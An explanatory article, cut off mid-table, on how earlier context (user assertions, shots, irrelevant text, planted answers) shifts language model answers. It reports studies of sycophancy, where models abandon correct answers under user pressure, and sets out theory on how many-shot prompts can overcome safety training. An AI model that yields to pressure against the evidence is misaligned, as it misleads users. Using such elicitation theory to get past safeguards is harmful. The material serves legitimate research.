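# How safety training, model size and long-context ability affect how far earlier context shifts a language model's answers

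## What contextual influence is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that processes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It adds one token to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. The text it processes at each step is its context. Contextual influence is any change in a model's output, wanted or not, that earlier text in the context causes. That earlier text may be a user's remark that the answer is B, a page of worked examples, an unrelated document, or one of the model's own earlier answers.

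Earlier context shifts some models' answers more than others', and researchers have looked to training, size and long-context ability for the reason. Training here mainly means safety training, which is later training that makes harmful outputs less likely, and training to follow instructions. Size means the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it has far fewer active parameters than total parameters. Long-context ability is how well a model uses information spread over a long input. A model may accept much longer inputs than it can use well. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several of these ways at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

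### What a context contains

Chat systems store a context as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses five labels. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the builder of an application that uses the model, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies, and tool messages hold the output of programs the model called, such as a search engine. Outside OpenAI, "system prompt" usually means any standing instructions at the top of the context, whoever wrote them. Documents have no label of their own and appear in user messages when a user pastes them in, or in tool messages when a tool returns them.

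The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens with markers between the messages. It has to learn in training to give a command in a web page less weight than a command from the user. The *Model Spec* ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and it gives no authority to assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking essentially unchanged. Text without authority can still supply facts and shift an answer.

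The application labels each message, so a developer can submit an "assistant" message that the model never wrote. OpenAI's developer reference says only that such messages are presumed to be the model's earlier output. Experimenters use this to insert an answer and test whether the model keeps to it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, the software shortens it, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed.

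### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting base model has learned language and a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and has not been trained as an assistant.

Everything after that is post-training. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference optimization. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce them. Preference optimization uses comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted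 scores. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO needs no reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Current recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and some further reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026).

Refusal training, one part of safety training, uses the same methods on different data. The prompts are harmful requests, and training rewards a refusal or a safe partial answer. Developers generally mix it with the other training, so the resulting instruction-tuned model has learned to follow instructions, please raters and refuse, all in one training process.

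### Kinds of influence

Researchers have studied a user's assertion more than any other kind of context. They call it sycophancy when a model gives way to a user's stated view or wish against the evidence. The assertion can appear in the prompt with the question or come after the model has answered. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests both positions and treats following a claim and abandoning a stated answer as separate behaviours. It also varies the speaker, from a professor of the subject to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Wording matters too. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a user who states the opposite opinion from one who only disputes the answer.

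A series of examples can shift a model's answers without any assertion. Each example, or shot, is a question with its answer, and the model continues the pattern. A user can teach a model a new format or task this way without changing its parameters. The model can also copy bad behaviour shown in the examples, and in several experiments the likelihood of that behaviour follows a power law in the number of shots.

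A model's earlier answers make it more likely to give the same answers again. Huang and Zhang measured this effect by planting, as a model's earlier answer, a verdict that the model gave in only a minority of its own samples. No user objected to the verdict. They then compared how often the model changed the verdict with how often it would have done so if it had sampled a new answer without seeing the verdict. On average, models changed a verdict planted without a rationale 0.53 times as often as this baseline, and one planted with a rationale 0.37 to 0.40 times as often.

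Irrelevant text also has an effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) coined the term contextual entrainment for a model's tendency to favour a token merely because it has appeared in the context. Adding the sentence "Bananas are yellow" before the prompt "Greece is located in" raised the score of "yellow", and adding a single random word raised that word's score. Context can help even when it does not contain the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at first completed a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with "love" or "football". Adding a sentence about Russia's primary language can steer it to "Spanish", because the added sentence shows which sense of "language" is meant.

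Other kinds of influence also include entrainment, because a user who asserts that the answer is B has put the letter B in the context. Yao and colleagues therefore included a control sentence that names an option without endorsing it. In every model they tested, this sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim, so much of what looks like deference to an expert may be closer to entrainment.

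Added length can also change a model's answer, even when the added text is blank and so contains no claim or example to sway it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked to work out x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. Without added spaces, it correctly answered 146. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, it restated every condition correctly, including that x2 equals 100, but concluded that x3 could not be determined.

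### Why zero influence is not the goal

A model that ignored all context would be useless, since the question itself is context. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that following instructions and learning from examples both depend on sensitivity to earlier tokens. Developers also write defaults that they intend context to change. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, for example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, although no context may lift the highest-level rules. The 2026 revision added several pages on the use of context. According to Mowshowitz, they instruct the model to adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request.

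The same difficulty arises with factual questions. If a model has made a mistake and a user objects, it should recheck its answer. In their arithmetic tests, Huang and Zhang found one model that reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, and another that abandoned correct answers without writing out any work. A study that counts every changed answer as a failure would penalize both models, even though the first was right to change.

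### Flips, shifts and yes/no answers

The most common measure is the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong when the experimenter adds the context. It is easy to understand and works on any model that returns text, but it needs a control because models also change their answers for no visible reason. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, planted verdicts on short moral stories and then had the user make a neutral remark about looking at the question again. After that remark, OLMo-3 7B at the end of its first stage of pretraining abandoned the planted verdict with an average probability of 0.46. An opposing opinion raised that probability by another 0.24, so roughly two thirds of the model's flips under pressure would have happened anyway. Huang and Zhang replay the same transcript with the user's line deleted and subtract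 the result.

A finer measure is the shift in log-probability, which is the difference between the log-probability of each possible answer with and without the added context. It can detect changes too small to alter the model's answer. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which are available for open models. For closed models, researchers usually have to sample many replies and count how often each answer appears.

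The logarithm matters because the same shift in log-odds produces a smaller change in probability near 0% and 100%. A context that multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by about 7.4 (a shift of 2 in natural logarithms) lowers one model's confidence in the correct answer from 73% to 27%, but another's only from 99.8% to 98.5%. In percentages, the second model seems almost unaffected, although its odds changed by the same factor. Huang and Cai compare individual questions on the logarithmic scale for this reason.

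Where the answers are yes and no, researchers also track the change in the share of each. A model under pressure may start saying "no" more often whatever the question is, and that can pass for a change of mind. Huang and Zhang ask about the same act in two ways, whether it was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of the two. Their measure of bias is

β = P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1,

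which is zero for a consistent model. If a model says yes to the first question 60% of the time and to the second 20% of the time, β is −0.2, a lean toward "no". They found that pressure shifted answers toward "no". Since "no, it was not wrong" and "no, it was not acceptable" are opposite verdicts, a test that used only one phrasing would have reported a moral shift in whichever direction that phrasing happened to allow.

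### Truth margin and push

Flip rates have a deeper problem, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Before a model produces a token it assigns each candidate a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens, because the conversion divides both probabilities by the same total and that total cancels. Take a question with a true answer and one particular false answer. The truth margin, S₀, is the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the false one before any pressure. Adding a piece of context t changes the margin by some amount ΔS:

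Sₜ = S₀ + ΔS

This notation comes from *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), which introduced the split in a comparison of 56 models. ΔS is negative when the context favours the false answer, and its absolute value is the push. The answer flips when the push exceeds the truth margin.

With two options, the probability of the truth is 1 / (1 + e^−S). A margin of 3 logits gives about 95%.

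| Truth margin | Push | Margin afterwards | Probability of the truth | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 3 | 95% | true |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% | true |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 27% | false (a flip) |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 73% | true |

A push of 4 flips the answer when the margin is 3. Training could prevent that flip by halving the push to 2, or by raising the margin to 5 without changing the push. Either change gives the original answer a probability of 73%, so an observer who sees only the answers cannot tell which one occurred.

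Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly, with margins of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5. If the context pushes against each answer with a strength of 4, four answers flip. Halving the push to 2 would flip only two. Doubling every margin while keeping the push at 4 would also flip two, because only the margins of 1 and 3 would be smaller than the push. The flip rate falls from 40% to 20% in both cases, but the context's weight is halved only in the first. If a model has large margins on everything, including its wrong answers, users will also find it harder to change those answers with valid corrections.

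To separate the push from the margin, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model got right into fifths by margin, then compared models at equal margins. They found that within a single model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between the smallest-margin fifth and the largest, while the margin grew several times over. A model's overall flip rate therefore depends mostly on how large its margins are.

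However, the same sentence can push different answers by different amounts. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that irrelevant text changed the margin roughly along a straight line, from m to am + b. With a = 0.8 and b = −1 (invented values), a margin of 3 falls to 1.4 and a margin of 10 falls to 7, so the push is larger for the more confident answer. With these values, only answers that began below 1.25 flip. The flips in the study clustered among answers with small starting margins, but this is only a tendency. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were highly decisive about moral scenarios but still often reversed their judgments when the scenario gained emotional details or a different set of consequences.

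Pushes are hard to compare between models because the scale of their logits can differ. If training doubled every logit, margins and pushes would also double but no answer would change, so the model would look more sensitive in raw units than it is in practice. De Marez and colleagues therefore report the push both in logits and relative to the spread of the model's own margins. Whether an answer flips depends on the logits, but the relative figure is a fairer measure of how responsive a model is for its level of confidence.

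These measurements are most straightforward for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Yao and colleagues checked whether the letter with the highest score was also the letter the model wrote. With a couple of exceptions, the two matched at least 98.5% of the time. The check does not cover models that reason at length before they answer. Such a model can come to accept or reject a claim while reasoning, and the margin at the first token would not capture that change.

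### Stand-ins for alignment strength

Unlike margins and pushes, alignment strength, loosely how much safety training a model has had and how well it holds, has no agreed unit. Developers seldom disclose how much of their training concerned safety. Safety training also targets distinct behaviours, so a model may reliably refuse dangerous requests and still abandon a correct sum when a user objects. Low contextual influence in general would be a poor definition of alignment strength, because good behaviour means yielding to some contexts and resisting others. Each study uses a proxy, and the choice of proxy affects what the result means.

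Many studies compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The two share an architecture, a size and a pretraining run, which removes a good deal of noise. But post-training shapes everything from formatting habits to refusals, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training. Some base models, such as OLMo-3 7B, have also seen instruction-style data before post-training begins. Huang and Cai found that OLMo-3 7B's yielding to an opposing opinion, measured against the neutral remark, rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps of the introduction of that data.

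Others use the number of training steps, or the stage a model has reached. Huang and Cai did this for 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. Later versions within one recipe have had more training, so their order is clear, but the order is unclear across recipes. From the same OLMo-3 7B base, one post-training route lowered the tendency to abandon a verdict under pressure and another raised it, each by roughly 0.15 or less. More steps bring a model closer to what its recipe rewards, which may not include resistance to pressure.

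The most direct proxy for refusal training is the refusal rate with an empty context, which is the share of harmful requests the model declines when nothing precedes them. This rate measures the starting margin but not the push. It is also insensitive near 100%. If every request had the same odds of refusal, a rate of 99% would correspond to a margin of 4.6 logits and a rate of 99.9% to 6.9. A context with a push of 5 logits would overcome the first margin but not the second, even though the two refusal rates differ by less than one percentage point.

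Outsiders comparing closed models often know only which generation each model belongs to. A newer release has presumably had more or better safety training than an older one from the same developer, but it may also differ in size, data and architecture, and outsiders rarely know by how much. The newer model can also be swayed more than the older one on one test and less on another. Huang and Zhang tested two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and the newer Sonnet 5, on the same moral stories. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the share of changed verdicts by 2.9 percentage points in Sonnet 4.6 and 25.5 in Sonnet 5. A hedged objection that named no alternative raised it by 15.2 points in Sonnet 4.6 and 4.0 in Sonnet 5.

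## What theory predicts about training, size and context length

The truth margin corresponds to the prior odds in probability theory, and the push corresponds to the evidence. Several theories of how models use context build on this correspondence. The best developed treats learning from shots, known as in-context learning, as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities. For each new observation, the rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

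### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced in-context learning to pretraining. Most documents keep to one subject and format. A short biography gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it has inferred what kind of document it is processing. The same skill lets it complete "Einstein was German, Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although ordinary biographies don't look like that list. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions from such examples become optimal as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the model has matched its pretraining data exactly, that those data include the pattern behind the examples, and that each example carries enough information to tell this pattern from the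 others. It also assumes that hidden Markov models generate the documents. These are simple random processes, much tidier than real text.

For an unwanted behaviour, the two hypotheses are roughly that the text comes from an assistant that behaves this way and that it comes from one that does not. Training sets the prior odds. If each shot is r times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, then

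odds after n shots = prior odds × rⁿ

Suppose that each shot doubles the odds (r = 2). The probability of the unwanted behaviour then grows as follows.

| Shots | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |

If each shot doubles the odds of a behaviour, prior odds of one in a thousand become even after about 10 shots, and prior odds of one in a million after about 20. Making the behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start therefore adds only about ten to the number of shots needed. On a log scale, the prior odds against the behaviour set a starting margin, and each shot reduces it by log 2, or about 0.7 logits. Training that weakened each shot would instead multiply the number needed. If each shot multiplied the odds by 1.41 rather than 2, the two cases would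 need twice as many shots, about 20 and 40.

In real models, later shots add less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, therefore replaced the straight line with a power of the number of shots N:

log-odds = b + c × N^(1−a)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, c is the strength of the evidence and a is the rate at which its value declines. With a = 0 the formula reduces to the simple account. As an illustration, suppose a = 0.5 and c is set so that 10 shots still overcome a prior of one in a thousand. A prior of one in a million has twice the log-odds to overcome. Because the evidence grows with the square root of N, that takes four times as many shots, or 40, compared with 20 in the simple account. Strong suppression therefore raises the number of shots needed by more than the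 table suggests, but the number is still finite.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 yes/no answers in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They also shifted the prior by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations. As the formula predicts, steering changed the log-odds by a constant amount regardless of the number of shots. Predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. The formula also predicted the number of shots at which the model adopted the persona. However, it describes averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts can differ.

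### What post-training changes in the account

The formula leaves open which of its terms post-training alters. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a law that can separate the possibilities. It gives the expected probability of the next example after n shots of the same behaviour:

probability = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

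ρ₊ is the prior of the behaviour in the examples, and ρ₋ is the prior of everything else. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of one such example under each, and K measures how much the model updates on a single shot. With K = 1, P₊ = 0.8 and P₋ = 0.4, each shot doubles the odds, as in the table. If ρ₊ is one in a thousand, the probability of the next example rises from 40% with no shots to 60% after ten, and then approaches a ceiling of 80%.

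If post-training lowers only ρ₊, enough shots will bring the behaviour back to the same ceiling. A fall in P₊ would lower the ceiling, because the model would have become less able to produce the behaviour. A fall in K would reduce the effect of each shot.

Arora and colleagues first fitted the law to small models they had trained from scratch on artificial sequences, drawn in equal amounts from five random processes. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and those with at least three layers (22 to 114 million parameters) learned from context. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on sequences from only one process, so the other four represented behaviours that a developer wants to suppress. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed the prior a great deal but left the model's knowledge of each process largely intact. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning,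 the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point.

This result implies that, after the same amount of safety training, a larger model would be easier to lead back to the suppressed behaviour. The evidence is thin, though. Even the largest of these models was tiny by current standards. Arora and colleagues also gave every model the same pretraining compute, so the three-layer model went through its data 27 times and the sixteen-layer model only 5 times. The difference in either size or number of passes could have affected how quickly the prior moved.

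DPO had a broader effect. The preferred answers were sequences from the favoured process, and the rejected ones were sequences from the other four. Training on these pairs lowered the probabilities the model assigned to examples from all five processes, including the favoured one. It also changed the shape of the learning curves, and every formula tested fitted them worse as DPO went on. "Post-training changes only the prior" is therefore a fair summary of light supervised fine-tuning in these experiments, but not of DPO.

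The researchers then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning, personality questions and harmful requests. Each prompt held as many examples as would fit in the context window. Many models performed worse near the end of the window, so the researchers discarded results from the last tenth. The Bayesian law fitted about as well as the non-Bayesian laws, with an average error of 0.163 compared with their 0.160 to 0.168. The researchers separately compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the fitted probability of that behaviour approached its maximum in both versions.

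Other curves fit equally well, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. There is also some evidence that they are not. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work in which models violated the martingale property, which requires that a learner's average prediction stay the same as it draws further examples from its own predictions. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the examples carries no information. The Bayesian account is safest as an approximation that separates a model's starting point from the effect of each example.

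### The theorem that a long enough prompt will succeed

In the table, a smaller prior delays the unwanted behaviour but never rules it out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. They describe the model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, with a small weight p, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − p. A scoring function rates the behaviour of each sentence from −1 to +1. If p is above zero, then some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly, on average, as the ill-behaved component is guaranteed to behave. A prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

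length = [log(1/p) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / d

The tolerance ε is how close to that level the behaviour must come. The distinguishability d is the minimum average amount that each new sentence from the ill-behaved component adds to the log-odds in favour of that component. The length depends on the logarithm of 1/p, which is why ten more shots were enough in the worked example. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/p) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20 for Llama models. With log(1/p) = 20, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a length of between two and three sentences.

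The theorem applies only if the two components remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and the ill-behaved one behaves badly after every possible prompt. People often leave out these conditions when they summarize the theorem as showing that a prompt can elicit anything a model has a non-zero chance of doing. The proof builds its prompt by sampling sentences from the ill-behaved component, which nobody can extract from a real model. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, not a long answer.

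To test the idea, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express disagreeable views and used it in place of the ill-behaved component. A few sentences sampled from the copy made the original chat model express such views too, and the number needed was roughly what the fitted values implied. A standard prompt telling the model to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

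Their analysis of conversations also includes the model's own replies. Early in a conversation, a well-trained model usually refuses, and the refusal stays in the context as evidence for the well-behaved component, which the user then has to outweigh. The guaranteed length therefore grows with the amount of text the model has written, and an attack spread over many turns needs more text in total than a single long prompt.

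When Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base model, they estimated a distinguishability, d, five times smaller than in the chat model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also separates it more sharply from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence becomes stronger evidence. If training cut the prior, p, from one in a thousand to one in a million while raising d from 1 to 5, the main term, log(1/p)/d, would fall from about 7 sentences to about 3. The safer model would then need a shorter prompt to shift it towards bad behaviour. Arora and colleagues' comparison of the two Llama 3.1 versions points the other way, because they attribute the difference to the prior alone. Each study compared only one pair of models, which is too little evidence to decide between them.

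### Why larger models may be moved more by noise

Neither account explains why size itself should matter. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. A small model can represent only a few features of its input, and pretraining selects the most useful ones. A larger model also represents less important features, so noise in those features can affect its answer.

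They worked this out for a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. Its task was to infer a linear relation from examples. Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. In this setting the size of the model is its rank r, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. After pretraining, the best model of rank r keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. If the smaller model already covers everything that a task requires, a model of larger rank R makes a larger error:

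extra error ≈ (R − r) / M × (signal strength + noise variance)

M is the number of examples in the context. With 16 examples and ranks of 4 and 12, the fraction is one half, so each added unit of noise variance adds half a unit more error to the larger model than to the smaller one. When the task depends on features that the smaller model lacks, the larger model benefits from covering them and can have the lower error overall. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-layer transformer, where they measured size by the number of attention heads.

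The researchers tested for this effect in real models by flipping labels. Each prompt contained 16 labeled sentences, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new sentence to classify. The researchers inverted a growing share of the example labels but graded the answer against the true label. They used five datasets and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate when the labels were correct, but their accuracy fell further as more labels were wrong. The smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and seldom dropped below chance. The pattern appeared in chat models and was at least as strong in base models.

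They also added an irrelevant sentence to a labelled review and measured attention in the final layer. Llama 2 13B attended mostly to the review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both the review and the added sentence. This result fits the theory, but it comes from only two models.

Earlier work found a similar relation with size. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could follow flipped labels so far that their accuracy fell well below chance, whereas small models kept to the labels' ordinary meanings. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) compared five models from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3 and found that sensitivity to wrong labels generally rose with size but levelled off after 6 billion parameters.

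However, the flipped-label test does not match the theory perfectly. The noise in the theorem is random, so it averages out, and the formula implies that the extra error shrinks tenfold when M grows from 16 to 160. Inverting every label instead creates a consistent pattern. A model that answers "negative" to a cheerful review after 16 inverted examples may have reasonably inferred that the prompt has swapped the two words. In Bayesian terms, the larger model has either drawn more evidence from each example or held a weaker prior for the usual meanings. The test cannot distinguish either explanation from distraction by noise.

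Another theory predicts, by contrast, that larger models are more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) also studies linear attention, but analyses how far an adversary can shift the task away from those seen in pretraining before performance suffers. The tolerable shift grows with the square root of the model's capacity, so four times the capacity allows twice the shift. Tests on 21 pretrained models supported this qualitatively, with diminishing returns in very deep ones. The two results are compatible because Shi and colleagues corrupt the examples, while *Bigger Is Safer* changes the task that the examples describe, and a greater ability to learn from context helps a model adapt to that change.

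### Why repeating a claim is not the same as adding evidence

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that repeating an assertion such as "the answer is B" need not overcome a model's prior, however many times it is repeated. If each repetition multiplied the odds of B, a thousand repetitions should overcome almost any prior. Their proof considers a prompt with a question, the same assertion repeated N times, and a cue for the answer. As N grows without limit, the model's internal state at the last token approaches a fixed value in every layer, so the probabilities of the possible answers also approach fixed values.

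This happens because attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens. Adding more 4s to a list of numbers brings the average closer to 4 but never past it, and adding copies of one sentence has a similar effect. The weights also depend on each copy's distance from the last token. The proof assumes that the model encodes distance with rotary position embedding, a common method. Under this method the weights oscillate within fixed bounds, so their long-run average settles too. The proof also assumes bounded internal values and an infinite context window.

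The limit depends on the model and the question. If it favours the asserted answer, enough repetition will make the model switch to it; otherwise, no amount will. Hu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters at up to 1,000 repetitions. At 1,000 repetitions, 87% to 100% of layers had stopped changing by their loosest criterion, and 34% to 95% by their strictest. In about 80% to 86% of cases on average, their estimate of the limit correctly predicted whether the model would change its preference.

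This does not contradict the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, whose prompts consist of new sentences that must each favour the ill-behaved component even after the model has processed all the earlier ones. A repeated sentence soon fails that condition. Once a text has stated something fifty times, a fifty-first statement is likely whichever hypothesis is true, so it barely changes the odds.

For example, if the first assertion of a false answer doubles its odds, and each repetition adds half as much to the log-odds as the one before, the odds can never rise by more than a factor of 4. A false answer that starts at odds of 1 to 2 passes even odds at the second assertion, but one that starts at 1 to 9 never gets above 4 to 9.

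The bounded-drift result applies only to identical blocks of text repeated within one unbroken prompt. The proof does not cover cases where a user rephrases the claim, gives a new reason or lets the model reply in between. Evidence can still accumulate over a long series of different examples. Under Arora and colleagues' law, every example has the same effect, but that effect is an average over different examples, so the law should not be applied to literal repetition.

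### What experiments can test

The Bayesian account predicts that a safety-trained model will need more examples before its answers shift, but that enough examples will still shift them. In the measured power laws relating this shift to the number of examples, safety training should change the starting point but not the rate of growth. Faster growth after safety training would support Wolf and colleagues' conjecture. Slower growth would mean that training had weakened the effect of the examples, which light fine-tuning did not do in Arora and colleagues' small models.

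Training a model to follow instructions should give commands in the context more weight, but it may give examples less. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened models' ability to follow examples with flipped labels, and that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols in place of the usual labels restored it. The effect of training should therefore depend on whether the context contains commands or examples, and on which of these the training rewarded.

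Theory gives no single prediction for model size. Shi and colleagues' argument implies that irrelevant or corrupted text pushes larger models more. If larger models also have larger truth margins, the flip rate could hide this effect, so researchers need to compare pushes at equal margins or, for mere mentions of a word, use the scaling laws for entrainment. By the same argument, a mixture-of-experts model should behave like a large dense model if its total parameters determine the number of features, but like a much smaller one if only its active parameters do.

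Better long-context ability should let a model use more of the shots in a long prompt. This would strengthen the effect of a long series of varied examples, but add little when the text repeats itself. The effect on resistance is less clear, because a model that forgets old shots may also forget whatever favoured good behaviour. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) represents forgetting by multiplying the current log-odds by a factor between 0 and 1 before each new observation. With a factor of 0.9 and shots that double the odds, the odds level off near 1,000 to 1 instead of growing without limit. But the discount also weakens the prior, so a prior of one in a thousand is overcome after 7 shots instead of 10. A model that forgets should therefore be harder to shift if training keeps the prior fixed and only the shots fade, but it may be easier to shift if the resistance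 comes from instructions at the start of the context.

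## Model families that differ only in size

Theory gives no single prediction for the effect of size, so it has to be tested, and model families allow the cleanest experiments. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built to the same design and trained on the same data. If the largest model follows a false statement less often than the smallest, a difference in data sources or safety training cannot be the reason. Size still has its effect partly because a larger model retains more of its training text, but that extra knowledge results from size, not from a separate choice by the developer.

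Two older families of base models suit this purpose, Cerebras-GPT from the chip company Cerebras and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Cerebras trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so its largest model processed over a hundred times as much text as its smallest. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same set of about 300 billion tokens, which makes Pythia the stricter test of the effect of parameter count.

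### Scaling laws for entrainment

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how contextual entrainment changes with size in both families. Each prompt ended with an unfinished factual sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and the facts covered 47 kinds of relation. Before the sentence, the researchers placed one of four kinds of context, each containing a wrong answer. They ran about 4.3 million prompts.

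| Kind of context | Example | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | mammals |
| Random | Telescope. | Telescope |

Entrainment, E, is the wrong answer's logit with the context minus its logit without it. For each kind of context, the researchers fitted a power law:

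E(N) = a × N^b

N is the number of parameters, a sets the overall level of entrainment, and the exponent b sets how fast entrainment changes with size. Doubling the size multiplies entrainment by 2^b, so each doubling cuts entrainment by about 20% for counterfactual statements (b = −0.33) and raises it by about 16% for random words (b = +0.22).

The Cerebras-GPT models run from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, a 117-fold range. For counterfactual statements, the law predicts a change by a factor of 117^−0.33, or about 0.21. The smallest model's entrainment was 9.69 logits, so the largest model's should be about 2.0. The measured value was 2.30. The same calculation for all four contexts gives:

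| Context | Exponent b | Measured at 111M | Predicted factor | Predicted at 13B | Measured at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.330 | 9.69 | 0.21 | 2.0 | 2.30 |
| Related | −0.135 | 7.06 | 0.53 | 3.7 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant | +0.091 | 3.02 | 1.54 | 4.7 | 4.61 |
| Random | +0.217 | 0.82 | 2.81 | 2.3 | 1.97 |

The predictions are close, but the intermediate sizes do not follow the curve evenly. From the smallest model to the largest, entrainment by false statements was 9.69, 7.99, 6.50, 4.54, 2.46, 2.77 and 2.30, with nearly all of the fall occurring by 2.7 billion parameters. Copying of random words stayed between 0.8 and 0.9 up to 590 million parameters, rose to 1.93 by 6.7 billion and then barely changed. Seven models are too few to distinguish a power law from a curve that levels off.

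In the check on Pythia, six models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters gave exponents with the same signs as Cerebras-GPT: −0.26 for counterfactual statements, −0.09 for related ones, +0.08 for irrelevant ones and +0.16 for random words. Entrainment by counterfactual statements fell from 4.85 to 2.06 logits, almost exactly as the fitted law predicts, while entrainment by random words rose from 1.68 to 2.78. Every Pythia model processed the same amount of text, so parameter count alone can produce these opposite trends. The exponents are smaller in magnitude than in Cerebras-GPT, which would be expected if some of the change there came from the extra text its larger models were trained on, but the two families also differ in other ways.

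### What happens to the answer

Entrainment describes only the wrong answer's score. Whether the model's answer changes also depends on the true answer's score, which the context can raise too. We can calculate the truth margin and the push from the Cerebras-GPT measurements, here in logits and averaged over all questions.

| Context | Margin at 111M | Push | Margin afterwards | Margin at 13B | Push | Margin afterwards |
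|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
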